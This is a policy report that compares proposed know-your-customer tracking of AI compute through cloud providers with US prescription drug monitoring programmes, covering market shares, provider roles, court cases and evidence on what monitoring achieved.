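# Tracking access to AI computing power and AI models through cloud providers

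## What it means to track a good through its intermediaries

Governments control some goods by putting duties on the firms that pass them on, as well as on the people who use them. When US pharmacies dispense opioids, they report it to state databases that doctors and pharmacists consult. Drug wholesalers report pharmacies whose orders look unusual, and banks report suspicious payments. Each of these firms is an intermediary, meaning that it stands between the maker of the good and the end user. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the good, and may not be the one that signed the contract.

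Since 2021, US officials have worked to extend the method to cloud computing, in which customers rent machines in distant data centres over the internet. Officials were first concerned about hackers who rented American servers, as Allison and Triolo (2024) recount in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. They later became concerned about the training of powerful AI models. The latest step is a US rule of November 2026. Some AI companies have also begun to check who may use their models.

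### Why the duty falls on the supplier

A state has too few inspectors to watch every patient, account holder or programmer. There are far fewer suppliers, and they already hold much of the useful information because they bill their customers. They can also turn a customer away before any harm happens, whereas prosecutors usually act afterwards.

Lawyers call firms in this position gatekeepers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold a party liable for misconduct that it did not commit or chiefly profit from, but might have prevented. His cases included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. The idea has since spread from professional advisers to very large companies, and Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, saw promise in it for regulators who are short of resources. He also warned that a badly designed scheme gives private firms wide and unaccountable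 authority. A supplier also has a reason to overlook misconduct, because its revenue comes from the customers it has to police. If it fears a penalty, it has a reason to refuse customers who have done nothing wrong.

Any scheme of this sort comes down to five steps:

- **Identify.** The supplier establishes who the customer is and, for a company, who ultimately owns or controls it (the beneficial owner).
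- **Record.** It keeps an account of what the customer took and when.
- **Compare.** It checks that account against what the customer said it wanted the good for, or against what similar customers take.
- **Report.** It tells the authorities about certain transactions, either all those above a set size or only those that look wrong.
- **Refuse.** It declines the sale or ends the service.

Banks call the work of identifying and comparing "know your customer", or KYC. The later steps depend heavily on the earlier ones. If a buyer opens five accounts under five names, the records show five small customers, and checking each account separately won't reveal that they are the same buyer. Dividing purchases among accounts or sellers is called splitting, and it is the standard way to evade any scheme that has a threshold.

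### Computing power and models

The good tracked here is the arithmetic that AI models run on. An accelerator is a chip built to do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. A FLOP is one calculation on decimal numbers. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second when it works with short, 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that figure as its yardstick. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who holds and who uses the world's AI chips, states most of its totals in "H100-equivalents".

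Compute, or computing power, can mean either a capacity, such as 10,000 chips, or an amount used, such as the total number of operations (FLOP) that went into one model. The two meanings are easy to confuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, used the second when it set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training runs. A single H100 at its rated speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many, so developers train on tens of thousands of chips at once.

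Compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that officials can detect the hardware, count it and restrict access to it. Data and algorithms are harder to regulate because they are easy to copy and carry off.

A customer can pay to use this hardware in two ways. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents machines in a data centre and runs its own software on them, so it can train a model and take the trained model away. With model access, it sends requests to a finished model through an app or a programming interface (API) and gets answers back, without receiving a copy of the model.

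### From the chip maker to the customer

The chip maker sells to a server maker, which builds the chips into racks of machines. The racks go to a data centre, a building with the power and cooling to run them. A cloud provider rents out the machines to customers, either directly or through a reseller that bundles the capacity and sells it on. One company may play several of these roles. Amazon, for instance, designs chips, owns data centres and runs the largest cloud.

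Each firm's place in the supply chain determines what it can observe. The chip maker knows how many chips it shipped and who paid for them, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that the buyer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will deploy the chips. The server maker learns a delivery address. A data-centre landlord can measure how much electricity its tenants' machines draw and knows who pays the rent, but doesn't know who has logged in to the machines.

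The cloud provider has the best view of its customers' computing use. Heim and colleagues report that providers already record customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, which machines they reserved and for how many hours, and the cluster's power use and network traffic. A customer can fake much of the personal information but can hardly alter the record of chips and hours, because the provider measures those itself. Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data, and they design their systems so that they cannot. As Allison and Triolo note, a provider will probably have to ask the customer how it tests a model for safety, or whether thieves have broken into its systems, and rely on the answer.

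When a customer rents computing power through a reseller, the cloud provider sees the reseller's account, and only the reseller knows who is behind it. Large companies resell too. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents capacity from "neoclouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is AI accelerators, and rents it on to its own customers.

### From the model developer to the user

Finished models reach users through a different chain. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model and sells access to it, either directly or through a cloud marketplace, where Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs the model on its own machines and offers it alongside other services. A software company buys access, builds an application that uses the model and sells the application to users.

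Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' own services brought in 20 to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models in 2025. It adds that a developer may lack operational control over the machines that run its models through these services.

A company that runs a model can, in principle, see far more than one that only rents out hardware, because it can read the requests sent to the model. But it is often less able to identify who sent them. Requests from an application arrive under the application company's account, and a customer who buys access through a marketplace has a contract with the cloud provider. The application company knows only what its sign-up form requires users to provide, and users may not know which model wrote the answer. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough hardware can run it privately, and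 there may be no supplier to place a duty on.

### How few firms hold the chips

The case for working through intermediaries depends on there being few of them, as there are near the top of the hardware chain. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures collected by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The underlying data do not cover every chip, and they omit chips smuggled into China.

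Companies don't necessarily rent out the AI chips they own. Meta has no cloud division, and Google uses a large part of its chips itself. The best recent figures for the rental business come from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. According to Synergy's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), Amazon had 26% of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together they had 61% of a market worth $167.7 billion that quarter. These are shares of all cloud infrastructure revenue, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of that revenue, so the shares are at best a rough guide to AI capacity.

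The three leaders' combined share has fallen from 63% a quarter earlier, according to the Synergy figures in ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026), which also counted nine neoclouds among the forty largest providers. Oracle and Alibaba follow the leaders with 4% each, SpaceX has 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic have 2% each, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). A scheme that applied only to the three largest clouds would miss nearly two-fifths of the revenue and several of the fastest-growing firms.

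Of the five largest AI developers, which Epoch AI tracks, OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their compute from outside providers. The other three, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), belong to companies that own data centres and run mainly on those companies' machines.

Suppliers of computing power are getting harder to distinguish from tenants. Meta has signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic has also become a supplier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers for the first time.

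Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and running smaller companies' models. A provider looking for the few customers training powerful models has to distinguish them from the customers using compute for these other purposes.

### Four roles for a compute provider

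Heim and colleagues set out what a government might ask of these firms, and many later proposals use their vocabulary. They give the compute provider four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and sabotage | Adequate against opportunists, not against well-resourced attackers |
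| Record keeper | Keeps high-level information on customers and their usage | Highly feasible; providers do it already |
| Verifier | Checks identities, and checks usage against what the customer declared | Likely feasible for identity, for the amount of compute and for the broad type of work; not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws access | Highly feasible for a whole account; not yet for one particular model |

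The verifier role covers identifying and comparing, and the enforcer role covers refusing. Securing has no counterpart among the five steps, because it protects the customer's property rather than policing the customer. Reporting belongs to none of the four roles. In many cases the provider would share its records only when it found a violation or received a legal demand, though regulators might want advance notice of the very largest training runs.

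The paper's argument for using providers is partly about cost. One provider serves several AI developers, and providers can already tell from the size of customers' bills which few could train a leading model. Its feasibility ratings deserve some caution because they draw on privacy policies, published research and interviews with providers, and no scheme of this kind was running when the paper appeared.

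The proposal is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company, or close partners. Both then gain from fast progress and from keeping quiet about a breach. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for providers. Three of the five largest developers are in that position, so the scheme seems to need these additions to work at all.

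### Where computing power differs from a drug

Much of the experience with tracking schemes comes from medicines. Unlike a pharmacist, who cannot take back a tablet once the patient has left the shop, a cloud provider can close an account in the middle of a job, so a mistake in identifying the customer need not be final. However, a trained model is a file, and if the customer has already copied it elsewhere, closing the account can only prevent them from training another.

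Patients use up prescription drugs, so inspectors can compare the number of pills a wholesaler shipped with the number pharmacies dispensed and look for a gap. An accelerator, by contrast, works for years and may pass from one tenant to another within an hour. Inspectors can learn who has capacity by counting chips, but they need a log of hours to learn who used it and for how long.

The last difference is that a prescription normally names the person who will take the drug, while a cloud customer may be a business with thousands of customers of its own, some of whom also resell access. Even if a cloud provider thoroughly verifies OpenAI's identity, for example, that doesn't identify any of the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

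## How a prescription drug monitoring programme works

A prescription drug monitoring programme (PDMP) is a state database that collects every pharmacy's records of the controlled drugs it dispenses. Because prescriptions name the patient, the state can add up what each person has received. US law ranks controlled drugs in five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, and doctors can't prescribe them. Schedule II contains the most dangerous drugs that doctors can prescribe, including oxycodone and fentanyl. The potential for abuse decreases from Schedule II to Schedule V, which includes some cough mixtures with codeine.

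### From the pharmacy counter to the state

Suppose a family doctor prescribes oxycodone to a woman with back pain. The programme's record begins when the pharmacist hands over the tablets and the pharmacy's software then fills in a standard electronic form. Every state uses some version of this form, according to the *PDMP Administrators' Orientation Guide* (2024), a handbook from PDMP TTAC, the federally funded centre that trains the people who run these databases. The form has separate segments for the pharmacy, the patient, the prescriber and the drug, and includes the date and quantity. It also has room for details of whoever dropped off the prescription or picked up the tablets, who may not be the patient.

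Most pharmacies send each day's records in one batch the next day. Fifty states now require reports within one business day, and Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Utah collect some or all of them in real time. Where pharmacies report in batches, a patient can collect drugs from two of them on the same afternoon before either sale appears in the database.

Software checks the records as they arrive for errors such as an impossible date of birth, a blank surname or an unknown drug code. Many programmes reject a whole file if more than 10% of its records have fatal errors or more than 20% have serious ones. The correct records in a rejected file also stay out of the database until the pharmacy sends the file again.

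A state agency is responsible for the data, but more than 80% of programmes use software that an outside company built and hosts. The agencies' own teams are small, with an average of 6.5 employees according to PDMP TTAC, and 13 programmes have two or fewer.

### Deciding which records belong to one person

Americans have no universal patient number, so the software has to use names, birth dates and addresses to work out which records describe the same person. State officials told the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance schemes, that this was their largest problem (*Report to Congress*, 2021). Patients share common names, change their names and move house, and pharmacies misspell names. Two pharmacies may also send the state different details for the same customer.

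Each state has its own algorithm for matching records to patients. If the algorithm is too strict, it splits one patient's records across several profiles, and if it is too loose, it merges the records of two people with similar details. In most states, a single employee reviews the uncertain matches and decides which to merge. Staff in one small state found 12,000 duplicate records in one month.

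Hospitals and private software firms match patient records with their own methods, which often produce different results from the state's. Matching across state lines is even less reliable. States can't always tell why a query fails to link the records of a patient they know has filled prescriptions in two states.

### Five prescribers and four pharmacies

An invented example shows what the database adds. Over 25 days, the woman with back pain sees four more prescribers, and all five prescribe her the same ordinary dose of four 5-milligram oxycodone tablets a day.

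| Day | Prescriber | Pharmacy | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Family doctor | A | 30 days |
| 8 | Dentist | B | 5 days |
| 15 | Emergency physician | C | 5 days |
| 18 | Surgeon | D | 14 days |
| 25 | Pain clinic | B | 30 days |

None of the prescribers or pharmacists has much reason to worry. Each prescriber knows of only one prescription unless the patient mentions the others. Pharmacies A, C and D fill one each. Pharmacy B fills two, but the dentist's tablets should have run out almost two weeks before she returns with the second prescription. If she pays cash for some of them, her insurer won't have a full list either.

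Together, the records show she has collected 336 tablets in 25 days, enough for 84 days at the prescribed dose. Doctors compare opioids by converting doses into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), and a milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 MME. Each prescription therefore comes to 30 MME a day. Three of them overlap from day 25 to day 30. If she takes the tablets as directed, her dose on those days is 90 MME, three times what any one prescriber ordered.

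A prescriber can look her up on the state's website or through the clinic's records software and get a list of the controlled drugs she has received. Some reports also give the MME, flag patients with many prescribers or include any history of overdose. With next-day reporting, the dentist would see the family doctor's prescription on day 8 and could decide that she needs no more tablets. The surgeon would see three prescriptions, and the pain clinic would see four.

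The patient may have an innocent explanation, such as a fall in which she broke a tooth and a wrist, which were then treated by doctors who never spoke to one another. The records show that she received the tablets, but not whether she took them, sold them or kept them. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Evidence-based practices to optimize prescriber use* (2016), a study of how states get doctors to consult these databases, recommends that a prescriber who finds a suspicious report talk to the patient, consult the other prescribers or refer the patient for treatment. Some doctors instead stop treating the patient.

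### When a patient crosses a threshold

These checks depend on someone looking up the patient's record. Many programmes also search the data themselves for what the Pew Charitable Trusts call a "multiple provider episode", in which a patient visits numerous prescribers or pharmacies for similar drugs within a short time. To automate the search, a state has to decide how many prescribers or pharmacies, within what period, count as an episode.

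Suppose the state sets the threshold at four prescribers and four pharmacies within three months. The woman reaches it on day 18. Once pharmacy D's record arrives, the programme can send an unsolicited report, which is a warning that nobody requested. The report may go to her prescribers and pharmacies and, in some states, to a licensing board or the police. If the state had set the threshold at five prescribers and five pharmacies, she would not have triggered a report, because she used only four pharmacies.

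A matching error could also hide her. If pharmacy B lists her under a former surname and the software fails to connect the two names, the database will show her as two patients, one with three prescribers and three pharmacies and the other with two prescribers and one pharmacy. Neither record would reach four prescribers and four pharmacies.

Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop the next sale. The prescriber still decides whether to write the prescription, and the pharmacist decides whether to fill it. In the terms used earlier, the state does the comparing and some of the reporting, but leaves the refusing to the professionals who see the patient.

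### Commercial risk scores

Software companies sell scores that summarise two years of prescriptions for doctors who may not have time to read them all. The best-known product is NarxCare, from Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss Health). It gives each patient separate scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, with higher scores indicating heavier or more complicated use.

Bamboo Health has told users roughly how the score is calculated. The software measures things such as the patient's number of prescribers and pharmacies, total dose and overlapping prescriptions over several periods of up to two years. It compares each figure with those of other patients and converts it to a common scale. The first two digits of the score are a weighted average of the results, and the last digit is the number of active prescriptions. On day 25 the woman in the example has three active opioid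 prescriptions, so her opioid score would end in 3. If her weighted average were 45, her score would be 453.

NarxCare also produces an overdose risk score on the same scale. It is a prediction from a statistical model that the company fitted to records of patients who died of overdoses, whereas the other three scores summarise past prescriptions. The company hasn't published the full formula for either kind of score. A doctor can see the prescriptions behind a score and some of the factors that raised it, but can't recalculate it or test whether the weights suit a particular patient.

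Public money has helped such tools spread. Fourteen states and one territory received special federal funding for their databases in 2019 and 2020, and nine of them planned to add alerts, risk scores or similar aids, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services.

### From paper forms to databases

In 1918 New York required doctors to use numbered state forms when they prescribed more than a certain quantity of heroin, cocaine, morphine, opium or codeine. Pharmacies had to send a copy to the health department within 24 hours of dispensing the drug. The state repealed the law three years later, but every monitoring programme since has included its main elements.

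California started the oldest surviving programme in 1939 and placed it in a new Bureau of Narcotic Enforcement. Doctors in the early programmes wrote Schedule II prescriptions on official duplicate or triplicate forms. With a triplicate form, the doctor kept one copy, the pharmacist kept another and the third went to the state by post. Each form had a serial number, so a pharmacist could ask the state whether a doctor had reported that form stolen.

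These programmes gave pharmacies up to 30 days to send in their copies, so investigators could use the records but they were almost no help to a doctor with a patient waiting. In the example above, the first copy might not have arrived until day 31, almost a week after the woman collected her fifth supply, and staff then had to type it into the state's files.

In 1990 Oklahoma became the first state to require pharmacies to send the data electronically. This removed the cost of printing forms and typing them up, which made it easier for other states to follow. In 1995 Nevada became the first to cover Schedules II to V. Officials in other states had known for some time that people seeking drugs to misuse or sell switched to drugs outside Schedule II because nobody was monitoring those drugs.

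In 2003 the federal government began offering grants to states that set up or improved a programme, and 27 programmes began between 2000 and 2010. Missouri was the last state to start a statewide programme, in 2023. By then, St. Louis County's health department had run its own for eight years.

### How states differ

At first, the databases were used mostly by investigators, and few doctors used them for years after gaining access. In 2014, about a third of eligible prescribers had registered in the typical state, according to figures Pew Charitable Trusts collected from 33 states. The average number of searches per prescriber ranged from 2.5 in Nebraska to 224 in Kentucky. Kentucky was the first state to require prescribers to consult the database in a broad range of cases, which probably explains much of that gap.

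Other states followed. Five had some duty to consult the database in 2010, and PDMP TTAC now counts all fifty and the District of Columbia. These laws differ considerably. Some require a search only before the first prescription, while others require further searches at set intervals during treatment. Some also place the duty on pharmacists. To save doctors time, all fifty states now let them delegate the search to a member of staff, which only Utah allowed in 2010.

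Some states send unsolicited reports only to prescribers, while others also send them to pharmacists, licensing boards or the police. Maine has let prescribers set their own thresholds for alerts. A low threshold flags more patients whose doctors are failing to coordinate, but also more whose treatment is sensible, and a team of two will struggle to review them all.

The agency in charge may be a health department, a law-enforcement body, a professional licensing board or an authority that licenses addiction services. PDMP TTAC says the goals are the same whichever agency runs the programme. But Pennsylvania moved its programme from the attorney general's office to the health department in 2016, which suggests it thought the choice mattered.

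States began sharing data with each other electronically only in 2010, twenty years after practitioners first gained access to the data, according to PDMP TTAC's *Interstate PDMP Access and Data Sharing Alignment* (2021). There is still no national database, and states differ in how long they keep records. A prescriber's request for another state's data goes through one of two hubs, RxCheck or PMP InterConnect, to that state's programme, which sends back a report if its rules allow that kind of user to have one. Because states share data only on request, a patient who splits her prescriptions between two states may stay below the threshold for an automatic alert in both.

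A state's database may also lack records of drugs that its residents receive from the federal Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, which run their own programmes.

### Whalen v. Roe

New York returned to prescription monitoring with a 1972 law. A few days before it took effect, a group of patients and doctors sued, arguing that a central computer file of patients' names violated a constitutional right to privacy. A lower court agreed and blocked that part of the law. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) and upheld the database.

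The challengers had evidence that the file discouraged treatment. One child had stopped taking a medicine because of it, one patient had started getting his drugs in another state, and one doctor refused to prescribe Schedule II drugs. The Court accepted that fear of the file had deterred some patients. But it noted that New York doctors were still writing roughly 100,000 Schedule II prescriptions a month, and that the state had left the decision to prescribe with the doctor and patient.

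New York's precautions also counted in its favour. Staff kept the computer tapes in a locked cabinet and ran the computer with no outside connection. Only 17 health department employees and 24 investigators had access to the files. The state had to destroy the forms after five years, and anyone who deliberately disclosed a patient's identity risked a year in prison.

The ruling didn't depend on whether the database worked. Twenty months after the law took effect, officials had used the computer data in just two investigations of particular patients. The Court held that a state may try a reasonable experiment, and that if the experiment produces only "a mountain of useless information", the legislature can end it.

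The justices explicitly left open how they would rule if officials leaked the data or a state built a system without comparable security. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, warned that computers greatly increase the potential for abuse and that future technology might need limits. Today's databases are much more open than the one he considered, since doctors, pharmacists and their delegates throughout a state can search them from their own desks.

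### Police access and the Oregon case

*Whalen* also largely did not address searches by the police. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. It often requires the police to get a warrant from a judge, who must first find probable cause to suspect a crime. The Court declined to apply the amendment to New York's routine collection of records, which it distinguished from a targeted search during a criminal investigation.

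States have filled the gap in different ways. According to PDMP TTAC, 28 programmes in 2022 required the police to produce a search warrant, court order or subpoena, while 26 accepted an active investigation or a similar justification. An agency can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge, so the first requirement is less strict than it sounds. The New Hampshire Pharmacy Board's *New Hampshire Code of Administrative Rules* requires a warrant or a court order based on probable cause. In Wisconsin, officers need only be working on a specific case to which the data reasonably relate, according to the state's programme, the Wisconsin ePDMP.

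Oregon's legislature chose the strict approach, which brought the state into conflict with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs. Federal law lets the DEA demand records by administrative subpoena, which it issues itself. In September 2012 it demanded one patient's records and a summary of everything two doctors had prescribed. Oregon refused and went to court. Four patients, a doctor and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) joined the case to make the broader argument that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant.

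The challenge to the DEA's subpoenas succeeded at first. In *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration*, the trial judge, Haggerty (2014), concluded that the subpoenas violated the Fourth Amendment, reasoning that a list of someone's drugs can reveal their medical conditions. Two of the patients in the case were taking testosterone for what the court called gender identity disorder, and another was taking a sedative for post-traumatic stress.

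The appeals court reversed him in 2017 without deciding whether he was right about privacy. In *Oregon Prescription Drug Monitoring Program v. U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration*, McKeown (2017) held for the court that the patients and the doctor had no standing, because the DEA hadn't asked for their records and they couldn't show that it was about to. She accepted that their fear of a future search was reasonable, but held that it wasn't enough. Oregon's own claim failed because the federal subpoena law overrides a state rule requiring a court order. Oregon can still refuse a subpoena, and the DEA must then ask a judge to enforce it.

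The DEA doesn't notify the people it investigates, as Haggerty had observed, so a patient may never learn of the search that would give them standing to sue.

Later cases addressed the privacy question. The manager of New Hampshire's programme resisted a DEA subpoena, arguing that states aren't "persons" who can receive one and that the patient had a reasonable expectation of privacy (CounselStack, *US Dep't of Justice v. Ricco Jonas*). The federal appeals court for New England enforced the subpoena in 2022. A year later, the court that had heard the Oregon case ruled on appeal that Myron Motley, who had been part of a conspiracy to distribute oxycodone and hydrocodone, had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the opioid records in Nevada's database (Bennett, *USA v. Motley*, 2023). The court relied on the government's long and close regulation of opioids (Justia, *USA v. Motley*, 2023),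 so its reasoning might not extend to a drug such as testosterone.

Every court to consider the matter has let the DEA's subpoena power override state limits, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar. State rules still bind state and local police, and the Oregon PDMP tells officers it won't release a patient's records in response to a subpoena.

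## What prescription monitoring achieved and what it cost patients

The Supreme Court upheld New York's database in 1977 without needing to decide whether it worked. Economists and public-health researchers have since tried to find out, mostly by comparing states that adopted a programme, or made one stricter, with states that did not. Most of the evidence suggests that a database changes little if doctors can ignore it, but that requiring them to check it reduces some suspicious patterns of prescribing. It is much less clear whether monitoring has saved lives, and some patients seem to have been left in pain.

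### Making doctors look

Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, used the differences in when states tightened their rules. Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states started a database without requiring doctors to use it. Ten others passed mandates, laws that require prescribers to consult the database in at least some circumstances. When New York's mandate began in 2013, searches of its database rose from fewer than 400 a day to more than 40,000.

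Buchmueller and Carey used insurance claims from a 5% sample of people on Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. They counted the patients who showed possible signs of misuse in each six-month period. They then compared the change in states that passed a mandate with the change over the same period in states that didn't, so that they wouldn't mistake a national trend for the effect of a law. Most of the studies described below use some version of this method, which economists call difference-in-differences.

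Databases without a mandate had no measurable benefit. Mandates reduced the share of Medicare patients taking any opioid by 2.4%, and had larger effects on several of the warning signs:

| Sign in a six-month period | Share of opioid patients | Change after a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| More than seven months' supply | 9% | Down 5% (borderline significance) |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | Under 9% | Down 6% |
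| Average above 120 MME a day | 1.7% | None |
| Five or more prescribers | 2.3% | Down 8% |
| Five or more pharmacies | 0.5% | Down 16% |
| Opioid poisoning, fatal or not | 0.2% | No clear change |

The changes are relative, so an 8% fall in patients with five or more prescribers means about two fewer in every thousand opioid patients. Behaviour changed more among patients who had used that many prescribers before the mandate. The share of them using five or more pharmacies fell by about a quarter.

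The mandates probably caused these changes. Buchmueller and Carey found no similar change in prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which people rarely misuse, and their results changed little when they left out any one state. The largest reductions in quantity came from the laws in five states, including Kentucky and New York, that required doctors to check every patient, not only those they found suspicious.

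However, some patients probably went elsewhere. After a mandate, residents obtained more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, although this result was only borderline significant. Poisonings didn't measurably fall even among patients who had previously used many prescribers. This is puzzling because such patients are much more likely to be poisoned. Buchmueller and Carey suggest that people who were misusing opioids may have found other ways to get them, which insurance claims wouldn't show.

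### Information or nuisance

A doctor who has to search a database before prescribing may prescribe less because she finds something worrying in it, or because she is busy and decides the prescription isn't worth the trouble of logging in. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, worked out how much each reason contributed in Kentucky, which began requiring a search before most opioid prescriptions in July 2012. The share of prescribers registered with the database rose from about 33% to 95% within a few months.

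One study used private insurance records of emergency department visits to compare Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate. Emergency departments suit this comparison because patients can't choose a doctor known to prescribe freely, and the doctor usually knows little about the patient's past prescriptions.

The method depends on patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous six months. A doctor who looks up one of these patients finds nothing that would make her refuse, so any fall in their prescriptions must come from the nuisance of searching. For patients with recent prescriptions, both the nuisance and the information she finds can reduce prescribing. If the nuisance deters doctors equally in both groups, the extra fall among patients with recent prescriptions is due to the information.

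After the mandate, the share of visits that led to an opioid prescription fell by 1.5 percentage points for patients with no recent opioid prescriptions and by 3.5 points for patients with recent ones. The nuisance therefore accounts for 1.5 points in both groups, and information for the other 2 points among patients with recent prescriptions. These patients made about 38% of Kentucky's emergency visits, so information reduced prescribing by about 0.8 points overall, roughly a third of the 2.3-point fall. In Alpert and colleagues' full model, which also accounts for diagnosis, information explains 31% of the fall and nuisance explains 69%.

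Doctors used what they found, and the prescribing rate for patients who had recently been to three or more prescribers or pharmacies fell by nearly 9 percentage points, or about 20%.

The nuisance also affected some patients much more than others. Among patients with no recent opioids who came in with a fracture or kidney stone, about 65% received an opioid both before and after the mandate. Among all patients with headaches, sprains or low back pain, which don't generally call for an opioid, the rate fell by 6 percentage points, or 16%. Doctors were apparently willing to search when they thought the patient needed the drug, so the extra work served as a crude, unplanned filter on prescriptions.

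The 69% figure comes from privately insured emergency department patients in one state. It may also partly reflect doctors who prescribed less because the mandate reminded them that the state was watching. The insurance records don't measure pain, so Alpert and colleagues couldn't check whether the patients who went without opioids were well treated. They did find that patients with no recent opioids were slightly less likely to return to an emergency department in the following year.

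Kentucky's law was unusually strict, and weaker laws may not have the same effect. Ukert and Polsky (2023) studied emergency visits in many states between 2010 and 2014 and found that only the broadest mandates reduced prescribing.

More recent mandates seem to have made little difference to surgeons' prescribing. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 states that introduced mandates in 2017 and 2018 with 10 that had none, using data on 597,455 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 and over. The shares of patients who were sent home with an opioid, and who had an overdose, emergency visit, hospital stay or death within 30 days, hardly changed. In the five states with the strictest mandates, prescriptions for more than a week's supply fell by 3 percentage points, but patients were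 just as likely to get an opioid. These results fit the Kentucky findings on fractures. A surgeon knows why the patient is in pain and may see little risk that the patient is collecting tablets from several doctors, so checking the prescription database is unlikely to change the decision.

### Why the difference matters for other schemes

Kentucky's experience shows that if a government copied prescription monitoring for another good and sales fell, most of the fall could come from the paperwork rather than from suppliers using the records to identify bad customers. To tell the two apart, the government would need to know whether sales had also fallen among customers with clean records.

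The distinction also affects how to design the check. Many states have been connecting their databases to the records software doctors ordinarily use, to make searches faster. Alpert and colleagues warn that this could weaken the programmes by making searches less of a nuisance, unless easier access to information makes up for it. There is little evidence either way, but they cite one study that found fewer opioid-related deaths in states that connected the two systems.

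Nuisance is also unlikely to filter cloud customers as well as it filters patients. An emergency doctor can confirm a fracture with an X-ray and knows how much the patient would benefit from an opioid, but a cloud provider has no equivalent test of whether a customer has a good reason to rent a thousand chips. A tedious form might discourage a university laboratory with a small budget, but a well-funded buyer with something to hide could pay someone to complete it.

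### Overdose deaths

States expanded these programmes largely because of overdoses. Fink, Schleimer and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses*, searched for every study of whether the programmes affected overdoses and found 17. Of the ten that examined whether overdose deaths changed after a state started a programme, three found a fall, six found no change and one found a rise.

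The studies that found a fall in deaths each covered only some states, and one covered only oxycodone deaths in Florida. The six that found no change used data from all fifty. The study that found a rise hadn't properly adjusted for differences between states from before the programmes began. Fink and colleagues concluded that the evidence was largely insufficient, with weak signs of fewer deaths where doctors had to consult the database or where pharmacies updated it often.

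The results for mandates are a little more encouraging. Of the three studies that accounted for lasting differences between states, two found fewer deaths from prescription opioids and one found no change. One of those two also found more deaths from heroin and cocaine.

The 2024 overview *Efficacy of interventions targeted at physician prescribers of opioids for chronic non-cancer pain* found the same disagreement among eight studies of opioid deaths. Four reported a fall, and four reported a rise or no change. Opioid-related hospital admissions and emergency visits fell after states introduced monitoring. These results may be compatible, since a programme can reduce harm from prescribed tablets while deaths from illegal opioids continue to rise.

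### Do people switch to illegal drugs?

People who depend on prescription opioids still need them when a doctor refuses. Some buy tablets on the street, but those tablets mostly came from prescriptions, so when doctors prescribe less, fewer reach the street and the price rises. Heroin and illegally made fentanyl then become cheaper than tablets, and buyers can't know how strong either is. Fink and colleagues cite researchers who spent time with heavy users in Philadelphia and San Francisco and found that people moved from tablets to heroin mainly because of the cost of tablets and the easy availability of cheaper heroin.

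It is harder to show that monitoring caused many people to switch to heroin. Six studies in the review by Fink and colleagues looked at heroin deaths. Three found an increase after states introduced monitoring, and the other three found small decreases that could have been due to chance.

The largest recent study of mandates, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* (Joshi, Jent and colleagues, 2025), analysed overdose deaths in 1,340 counties between 2013 and 2020, when the number of states with mandates grew from two to 36. After adjusting for other laws and local conditions, it found that a mandate was associated with 15% more deaths from all opioids. Deaths from the group of opioids that includes oxycodone and hydrocodone, the usual prescription painkillers, were about the same, as would be expected if people switched from these painkillers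 to other opioids.

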